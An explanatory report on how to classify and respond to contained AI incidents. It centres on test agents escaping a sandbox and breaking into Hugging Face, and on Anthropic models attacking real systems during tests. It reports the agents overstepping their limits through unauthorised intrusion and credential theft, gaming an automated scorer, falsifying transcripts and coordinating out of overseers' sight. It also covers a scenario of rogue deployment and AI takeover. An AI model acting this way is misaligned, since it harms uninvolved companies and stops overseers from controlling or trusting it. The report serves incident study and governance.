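# Classifying and responding to serious but non-existential AI incidents

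## What counts as a serious but contained AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. An incident is serious but contained when it does real damage, such as stealing data, disabling a company's systems, or deceiving or exposing thousands of people, but the damage is limited and people can stop it and repair most of it. Such incidents are more serious than everyday software faults but less serious than catastrophes that kill large numbers of people or wreck an economy.

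In one small case, an AI coding agent (a program that writes and submits software without a person steering each step) proposed a change to a software project, and the maintainer rejected it. The agent then researched the maintainer and publicly targeted them. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) used the episode in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* as one of ten test cases for rules on when to escalate an incident to a higher authority. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on. The incident was about as contained as they get, since there was one target and no infrastructure failed, but it is still hard to say how much harm it did or who was responsible for responding.

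### The basic terms

The developer (a "provider" in European Union law) is the organisation that builds a model, and the deployer is the one that puts it to use. In the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), a deployer is anyone, including a hospital, a law firm or an attacker, who selected, operated or authorised the system in its real setting. In the coding-agent case, the deployer is whoever started the agent.

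A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or a safeguard. Security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained roughly 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which programs use to log in. Gomez and colleagues class this as a strong near miss because the harm was low and an attacker with the same access could have done much more harm. A hazard is a circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. The open database was a hazard from the day it went online, whether or not anyone had found it.

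Three more terms describe causes. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, such as a fraudster generating a convincing fake video. The system may work exactly as its makers designed it. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer and user did not intend. A malfunction is a simpler failure, such as when a legal drafting tool invents a precedent and a lawyer files it in court. Usage varies, and *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) treats misalignment as one kind of malfunction and calls any other kind a "pure malfunction".

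These labels leave out a lot. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of incident reports, the Georgetown University research centre CSET lists six routes to harm, including attacks on AI systems, failures of human oversight and "integration harm". So the fault often lies partly outside the model. The labels can also be hard to apply. Gomez and colleagues classify the coding agent incident as misalignment, but while the operator remains unknown, it is difficult to rule out that a person directed the agent to act as it did.

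### The OECD's ladder

The most widely borrowed set of categories comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) proposed the five categories after a survey of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws.

| Category | Has harm occurred? | Test for entry |
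|---|---|---|
| Hazard | No | An AI incident could plausibly follow |
| Serious hazard | No | A serious incident or a disaster could plausibly follow |
| Incident | Yes | An AI system led, directly or indirectly, to a listed kind of harm |
| Serious incident | Yes | Someone died, or the harm was serious; for critical infrastructure, the disruption must be serious and also irreversible |
| Disaster | Yes | The event disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its own capacity to cope |

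The listed kinds of harm are damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda interpret the list broadly, counting psychological harm as damage to health and a company's financial and reputational losses as harm to property. They also count deliberate misuse as a form of use. Near misses count as hazards, however close they came to causing harm.

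The two hazard levels cover what might happen and the other three cover what did happen, so a serious hazard can deserve a faster response than a minor incident ranked above it.

The word "irreversible" causes more trouble. Suppose an AI malfunction blacks out a region for four days and engineers then restore the power. That is a serious disruption of critical infrastructure by any ordinary standard, but nobody could call it irreversible, so it fails the infrastructure test. It becomes a serious incident only if somebody died or suffered serious harm to health, or if the losses amount to serious harm under another heading. A contained incident is recoverable by definition, which means the infrastructure test will almost never catch one. Most will have to qualify as serious harm to property, and the OECD attaches no figure to that phrase. Perset and Aranda leave the judgement of seriousness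 to each jurisdiction. (They aligned their wording with the draft of the EU's AI Act, whose legal definition of a "serious incident" has the same condition.)

Under these definitions, a "series of events" can also be an incident, and small incidents can add up to a serious one. This matters more for AI than for most technologies. Thousands of people, acting without coordination, used the chatbot Grok's image generator to make sexualised pictures of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour by the count that Gomez and colleagues cite. An assessor who looked at each picture separately would badly underrate the seriousness of the incident.

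### The AI Incident Database's wider net

The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms, counts an event as an incident if an AI system played an important causal part in it and the event allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. This definition is broader than the OECD's because it includes alleged harms and near harms.

"Alleged" means that the archive collects public claims of harm without ruling on whether each one is true. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 of the database's incidents and concluded that uncertainty about cause, extent and severity is unavoidable in this kind of reporting. An archive that waited for proof would probably contain few entries. But because this one doesn't wait, a rising number of entries reflects allegations and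 press attention as well as harm.

"Near harm" covers only some of what the OECD classifies as hazards, because Atherton and McGregor require that something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot's dangerous movement counts as near harm if a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the movement and shuts itself down, since that is a built-in safeguard. The rule keeps the archive manageable, but it also excludes cases where a safeguard barely worked, which a safety engineer would want to know about.

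AI Incident Database editors leave out an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. This rules out a data breach at an AI company caused by a failure of ordinary access controls. The editors also normally exclude routine downtime and model errors that never leave testing. Weaknesses that nobody has exploited go into a separate class called "issues". One example is research in which small changes to a street sign fooled a vision system. The bar is otherwise low, and a court filing that someone later corrected can qualify.

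*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing definitions into those that require realised harm, including the OECD's and the EU's, and those that also include potential harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, but notes that no consensus existed as of July 2025. According to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, experts at a closed session in London in December 2025 said that a narrow definition misses early warnings, while a broad one overwhelms the people who read the reports with noise. A narrow definition suits a legal duty with penalties attached, while a broad one is better for an archive meant for learning.

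Some harm falls outside both. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues call this a "standing condition". It has no start date and no single event to report, so a definition based on events doesn't cover it.

### Incidents, emergencies and crises

The OECD's categories sort events by the harm they did or might do. The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, uses terms that describe how an event develops. In a May 2025 explainer for the organisation, M. L. M. Nguyen distinguished AI incidents from AI emergencies and AI crises, and proposed preparation for crises as a governance goal in its own right. The Future Society has kept these terms in its later work, where an incident can escalate into an emergency or crisis if it is detected late or the response fails.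 In this usage, a contained incident is one that did not escalate, perhaps because somebody intervened in time or because it had no potential to escalate.

Whether people treat an event as a crisis also depends on how they describe it. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) looked at past crises in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study from the policy institute Chatham House. They found that framing helps determine whether an incident is seen as an isolated failure or as a larger threat that calls for exceptional measures. So two governments could agree on the facts of a breach and still disagree about whether it is a crisis.

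The terms mean different things to different authors. *Catalyzing Crisis*, a 2024 report by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers for the Washington think tank CNAS, uses "emergency" for the smallest of four sizes of crisis, the kind that local authorities handle. The larger three are disasters, catastrophes and existential risks.

### Where containment ends

A contained incident differs from a catastrophic or existential one in the scale of the harm, how far it spreads, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether institutions can still respond.

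Scale is the easiest criterion to quantify. California's law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Much emergency planning starts well above the level of a contained incident. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) rates its scenarios as systemic or national, global catastrophic, or existential, and many contained incidents would fall below the lowest of these levels. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the authorities have in mind catastrophes worse than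 those faulty software ordinarily causes.

Spread, meaning how many places, systems or countries the harm reaches, is a poor guide to severity on its own. Whether someone can interrupt the harm, which Stix and colleagues call persistence, matters more. They sort scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system into three groups by severity and persistence: "deviation", which causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and ends in extinction. The term "bounded" can mislead, because such an event could badly damage a country and could be a catastrophe by California's measure.

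Gomez and colleagues assess four layers of reversibility in order, asking whether responders can halt the event, regain control of the system, restore the previous technical state, and restore the previous state of society. Responders may achieve the first three but not the last. For example, a company that has rebuilt every server still cannot make stolen medical records secret again.

The capacity of institutions probably matters most, because it shapes the other three. Drexel and Withers describe a catastrophe as an event that demands the highest level of state response and has effects that the state at first cannot manage or mismanages. An existential event, in their account, threatens to overwhelm all states at once. The OECD's test for a disaster rests on the same idea. Awkwardly, this makes the category depend partly on the victim. The same attack might be a manageable disruption for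 a country with good backups and practised responders but a catastrophe for one without them, and nobody can be sure which it was until the response has succeeded or failed.

An AI incident can spread widely without being equally severe, as an invented example shows. A company sells an AI agent that manages appointment books for dental surgeries. After a faulty update, the agent misidentifies confirmed bookings as duplicates and deletes 100,000 of them overnight at 4,000 surgeries in eleven countries. By morning the developer has revoked the agent's access. The surgeries restore their books from backups over two days and lose about €2,000 each, or €8 million in total, and some patients wait another month for a filling. The event was contained even though it affected eleven countries. It is an incident under the OECD's definitions, but whether it is a serious one depends on how a given regulator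 interprets "serious harm to property".

Suppose the same fault affects one hospital's list of urgent heart operations and a patient dies. This is immediately a serious incident, even though it affected only one building and cost far less money. It is still contained because the harm stopped there and the hospital recovered. "Recoverable" describes systems and institutions, so it is the wrong word to use with the patient's family.

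### Two meanings of "contained"

AI researchers also use "contained" in another sense. They often test models in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep a model's actions away from real systems, and they say that containment held if the model stayed inside. In "contained incident", the word describes the harm instead. If a model breaks out of its sandbox, reaches a stranger's server and does damage that the owner repairs in an afternoon, containment has failed but the incident is contained. A model that its developer has released to the public has no sandbox to escape from, and someone could still use it to do catastrophic harm. When a sandbox does hold, there is usually no incident, though the attempted escape may be a near miss worth studying.

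### Who acts

Four parties may have to act when an incident occurs. The developer can change the model, restrict it or withdraw it from every customer at once. The deployer can switch off its own installation and cut the system's permissions. The affected operator, the organisation whose systems or customers were harmed, has to stop the damage, keep the evidence and restore service. It may never have bought an AI product. The regulator receives reports where a law requires them and may have power to order changes.

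Developers understand how the model behaves and deployers see what it does in the world, but The Future Society notes that confidentiality clauses typically stop them from seeing each other's data. Gomez and colleagues add that the early signs of trouble are visible almost entirely to developers, who have the least incentive to report them. Automated monitoring helps only partly. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. In government, the AI safety institutes that several countries have set up have much of the technical expertise but no enforcement powers, while regulators tend to have the powers but lack the expertise. Sometimes the developer and deployer are not even known, as was the case for the maintainer whom the coding agent targeted.

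## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person told them to do it. OpenAI was the developer and deployer, and Hugging Face was the affected operator. The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems for less than three days before the company contained the incident by locking them out and rebuilding the affected machines.

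The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking because it wanted to measure their full ability. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI said in its technical report of 26 August that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal server that supplied them with software packages.

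In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Both companies had first thought that the agents went there to steal the answers. But within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to generate a correct answer to any task. They had also concluded that the scorer would check how they got their answers. The scorer OpenAI was using made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

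About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public in a version with more safeguards.

### The warnings before the break-in

OpenAI staff first noticed a sign of trouble around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in. During training, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on the package server. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI's report doesn't name the team or anyone the team told.

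On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before, but responders did not find evidence of this until 5 July.

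This was probably the best chance to prevent the attack, since the responders had correctly identified much of what was happening. OpenAI's report gives no reason for the advice. A plausible explanation is that a hacking test sets off hacking alarms even when it is running as intended, so staff can easily attribute an alarm to the test.

The agents carried on until they overloaded the server, which went down late on 4 July. The next day OpenAI opened a security incident, found the unauthorised administrator account, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Staff had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. They blocked the route the agents had used to gain administrator rights, and on 6 July they reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents had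 regained internet access.

OpenAI had treated the outage as a software security problem and quickly fixed the software, but the same research model went back to the same impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. One team had seen the board in May and the on-call responders had identified it in June, but this information did not reach the people who decided to restart the tests.

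OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on the same day. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the shorter public version, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have".

### Three days inside Hugging Face

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and it shared them with the other agents. Early on 11 July, agents extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face's production systems, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. They had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines less than 13 hours after taking over a single worker (a server process that handles datasets).

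According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 production workers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, private network and messaging system. They also altered one private repository and proposed a change to its code, though the change never reached a product. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or on how its products worked.

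Hugging Face's customers lost little. The company's forensic summary, reproduced by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists about 17,600 actions by the agents. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym and a similar test called CyberGym. They also read some records of search queries. Public models and published software packages were intact.

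The attack also affected customers of other companies. In a July update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack. The agents also took over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet, and launched the attack on Hugging Face from there. They did not breach Modal's own platform.

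The OECD's incident monitor listed the event as *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) and labelled it direct harm to property and organisational assets. That makes it an incident under the OECD's definitions, but not necessarily a serious one. OpenAI's report does not estimate the cost of the damage, so it is hard to judge whether the harm to property was serious.

### How Hugging Face responded

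Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that it uses a language model to sort security alerts, and that a combination of signals revealed the compromise. Staff cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The last action in the forensic record is at 14:14 UTC that day, about 58 hours after the agents extracted the first production secrets. The company then closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. It advised all its users to replace their access tokens.

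Fifty-eight hours is slow against an attacker that needed 13 hours to spread across several clusters. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the forensic report by the IT company noze, says that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody gave them a high enough priority to connect them in time. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful one. The agents did most of their work over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

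To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face staff needed an AI model to read the recorded actions, including the attack code. The commercial models they tried first unexpectedly refused, because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. Staff ran it on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Hugging Face now recommends that defenders choose and test such a model before they need it.

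Hugging Face had ended the harm to its own systems but could not stop the agents. On 16 July it still did not know which model had powered the attack or which company was running it. The tests at OpenAI continued for six days after the agents lost access to Hugging Face.

### How OpenAI found out

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as one of its customers, to ask whether the break-in had exposed any of OpenAI's data.

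Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged odd account activity on the package server. The alert did not point to Hugging Face. Responders linked it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets from one of OpenAI's cloud services and took control of a machine in the company's research network.

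The connection to Hugging Face emerged on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted the company so it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. Both companies had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server in their evidence. The programmer Simon Willison, who compiled a timeline from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, called the exchange about the credentials his favourite detail. It is also slightly alarming, because attribution depended on a routine courtesy call from an OpenAI employee.

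OpenAI told Hugging Face about its suspicion the same day and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model responsible. On 29 July, it found one more version from the same family still running and shut it down.

The delays below come from OpenAI's event log and Hugging Face's forensic record.

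| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team sees the message board and internet access (about 26 May) | OpenAI opens a security incident (5 July) | About 40 days |
| Monitoring alert (27 June) | First production secrets taken from Hugging Face (11 July) | 14 days |
| Tests resume (7 July) | First production secrets taken (11 July) | 4 days |
| First production secrets taken (11 July) | Last recorded action at Hugging Face (13 July) | About 58 hours |
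| First production secrets taken (11 July) | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face (20 July) | 9 days |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack (16 July) | OpenAI links it to its own agents (20 July) | 4 days |
| OpenAI's alert (19 July, 12:03 UTC) | Staff begin stopping the tests (17:37 UTC) | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI's alert (19 July) | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model (25 July) | 6 days |

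OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it learned what had happened, and told the public a day later. The long delays all came earlier, when staff had evidence of a problem but did not pass it on or act on it. OpenAI would have largely complied with a law that sets a reporting deadline from when a company becomes aware of an incident, because such a law would not count those earlier delays.

### The outside investigation

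OpenAI invited two outside organisations to study what the agents had done: METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them all isolated from each other. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

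The investigators also found that many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, because they expected the results to be useful or because other agents had asked for help. Some declined, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical. We won't." The refusals did not alert anyone. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* highlights the finding that between three and six agents briefly considered telling a human about the hacking or cheating, but none did.

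These findings are far more detailed than anything outsiders usually learn about a failure inside an AI company. They have four main limits.

- **Scope.** OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The safeguards, the extent of the breach, the training that produced the behaviour and OpenAI's response were all out of scope. The alert of 27 June falls within the dates, but the decision to let the run continue was not among the questions, so the only account of it is OpenAI's own.
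- **Access.** The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. Nor could they search OpenAI's systems. They asked for data, and OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board.
- **Evidence.** Many transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. It made errors, and as one of the two models in the attack it was an awkward choice of assistant. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them. In addition, agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although every case that the investigators found was a small and obvious test.
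- **Publication.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to thirty extracts. The investigators say that, except where they note it, nothing important to their conclusions was lost.

METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators also say they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

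Some readers thought the restrictions went too far. In a LessWrong comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader described "a surprising degree of limitations", but added that OpenAI had let the team return twice when the first data proved insufficient. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that the team discovered the efforts to falsify transcripts on its second-to-last day, so the two days on site originally planned would probably not have been enough to find them.

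OpenAI's own disclosures also drew complaints. On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI's report came out a month later, but Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that it still left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly fill this gap. They report that OpenAI told each agent to use only one specified weakness and warned that the agent would fail if it used any other approach.

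A more basic complaint, made in the LessWrong post *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, is that people know about the problems inside OpenAI only because the agents happened to hit another company. This seems right for the events of May and June, which had harmed nobody outside OpenAI and which OpenAI had not made public. Platformer adds that OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail. California's reporting law, which legislators wrote with catastrophic risks in mind, did not apply, and whether the European Union's did depends on the meaning of "serious incident".

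### OpenAI's new response rules

OpenAI has since rewritten its procedures for this kind of event. Most of the changes concern who must act on a warning and how quickly.

Once OpenAI finishes the framework, an incident's severity will determine the response. The triggers for escalation include an agent trying to get past a boundary, agents coordinating across separate runs without permission, and agents defeating another company's security controls. OpenAI's agents had done the first two by late May.

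The time limits apply to monitoring the models' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. When a monitor detects something concerning, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

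Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the run unless somebody can show that nothing is wrong. On 27 June, the default was to continue the run until somebody found a reason to stop it. If OpenAI had applied the new rule to the 12:03 alert on 19 July and classed that alert as severe, it would have paused the run by 13:03. The agents did not read the 956 secrets until 14:43.

The new protocol will also specify who can pause or end a test, isolate systems, notify affected companies and approve a restart. A rule on restarts would have been useful on 7 July, when the tests resumed before anyone in charge had understood the message board. The published rules give staff an hour to stop a dangerous test but set no deadline for telling an affected company.

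OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, because the agents often stated in their reasoning what they were doing, and the monitors were not running on these tests. But OpenAI refined its monitoring on this kind of behaviour after the breach, so it has partly tested the monitoring on a case where it already knew the answer. METR and Redwood did not check the claim. An alert on 9 or 10 July would also have been at least the fourth warning. OpenAI's staff had noticed that something was wrong on the earlier occasions, so better detection would have helped only if someone had also been obliged to act on it.

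Some of the changes have slowed OpenAI's model development. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

### A warning shot or a security failure

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It sees the attack as evidence that agents without enough safeguards can now get around their controls and do dangerous things nobody asked for, and that a real loss of control has become possible.

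Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, went further in her post, writing that the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a complete takeover by AI. She was estimating how far AI behavior had progressed between two points, not the probability of a takeover. The starting point was the cheating that developers had reported about six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that it would pass. The end point was AI systems seizing power, first over the company that built them. She said this was her personal view, not METR's.

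On 30 August, after readers asked what she meant, Cotra explained that the attack was a large jump from the earlier cases in the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their aims and their willingness to deceive. After another jump of that size, she argued, agents might try to set up a "rogue deployment", meaning copies of themselves that run secretly inside the company. These copies could bring in newer models, weaken the monitoring and gain influence as the company handed more of its work to AI. She thought agents would probably be capable of a rogue deployment within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, but she put no date on a takeover.

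The main evidence for her view is how the agents behaved once they found each other. Some ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though this would probably make them fail their own task. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but went ahead. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly worried in a newsletter that Platformer quotes that AI systems may be better at coordinating than people, and much faster.

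Other people see mainly a security failure that did limited harm. Schneier compared the attack to the Morris worm, a 1988 program that spread across the early internet after its author lost control of an experiment, and asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under American computer crime law. One reason, according to the researcher Marcus Hutchins in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, is that the offence requires someone to hack knowingly. He also dismissed OpenAI's first statement as "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". In its summary, noze blames three ordinary mistakes at Hugging Face, including an account with far more permissions than it needed. Under Cotra's post, a commenter asked why OpenAI had not run the tests on machines connected to nothing else.

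The agents' restraint inside Hugging Face supports this reading. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's forensic report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it issued a destructive command to the cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. Greenblatt (2026) noted in a summary for Redwood that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the automated scorer. The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software from its public products.

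The sceptics have the better case about the harm, since nobody was hurt, customers lost very little and Hugging Face recovered. Their account of the cause is less convincing. OpenAI fixed its security on 5 and 6 July, but the agents found another way out within two days. Better isolation would probably have stopped this attack, but it would not have changed what the agents were trying to do. In *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026), researchers said that security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The agents also held credentials for Hugging Face's production databases, so the damage was limited in large part because of what they happened to be looking for.

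Cotra's estimate is much harder to assess. Nobody has a scale that runs from cheating on a test to taking over the world, and Cotra made clear with the words "feels like" that she was placing the incident by intuition. The most useful evidence would come from 13 to 19 July, when agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, argued that the public evidence does not rule out that agents set up a lasting rogue deployment there, although he doubted that they had. OpenAI says that it removed the footholds it knew about and rebuilt the cluster, but METR and Redwood were not asked to check.

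## Other AI tests that reached real systems in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face was one of several cases in 2026 in which a model under test reached the systems of people who had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. British government testers reported another in August. In October Anthropic disclosed some smaller incidents, including 20 visa applications that a model filed on a live US government website. Meta and Google also confirmed cases of their own. The Anthropic cases are hard to rate because the known damage is small, but they exposed serious faults in how the models reasoned and how the company supervised its tests.

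### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the chronology. Staff began the review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day they had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. They sent notices to the three affected organisations on Monday 27 July and published their account on 30 July. By then Anthropic had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

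The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, an outside company that builds such exercises, supplied the environment. Claude was told that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. The instructions set no limits on where Claude could look for the data. As in OpenAI's tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in the public versions.

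In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It took login credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In July, Anthropic considered this the most serious impact of the three incidents. In September, it added that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and had deleted records, which is worse than reading them.

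After failing to reach its fictional target, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later identified the machine it had entered as unrelated to the exercise, and stopped.

The third model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Early in the run it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers around it showed the year as 2026. Fifteen real systems installed the package in the hour or so before PyPI's automatic defences removed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that machine to get into the company's database.

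Anthropic's first search had missed some records. In August, while collecting files for METR, staff found another set of tests with internet access that included a fourth incident, from January. After trying and failing to abort its task, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems. Anthropic disclosed the incident in its longer assessment on 9 September and said it had already notified everyone affected.

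Finding the fourth incident had also led Anthropic to widen its search to about 481 million transcripts before it published the assessment. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that Claude had been told it was offline and so reasonably assumed that the real systems it found were part of the exercise. Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew most of that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said about them.

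The change came mainly from experiments on the Mythos 5 case. Staff restarted the model from chosen points in the transcript and edited the evidence. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it behaved in much the same way. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Staff also showed individual results from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding history, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but something about being in the middle of the task led it to discount that evidence.

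Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and pairs it with recklessness, which means continuing a task even when that could cause harm. The two appeared in different proportions. Opus 4.7 did not deny that its target was real, but it assumed that it was allowed to attack the company and almost never checked. It attacked much less often when staff added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

In July, Anthropic pointed out that its newest model, the research model, was the one that had stopped its attack, and took this as grounds for cautious optimism. In later experiments, staff reran the model from points in the same transcript, and it usually continued the attack. This weakens the case for optimism and suggests that the model had stopped partly by luck.

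The cause matters a great deal for severity, even though the damage to the security company is the same either way. If the cause is an open connection, an engineer can close it and end the incident, but if the model tends to explain away evidence that it is hurting someone, the same fault can appear wherever it has a difficult task and some power to act. Someone rating the incident on 30 July from Anthropic's account could fairly have called it minor, but would have had to reconsider on 9 September, even though there was no new victim or loss in that case.

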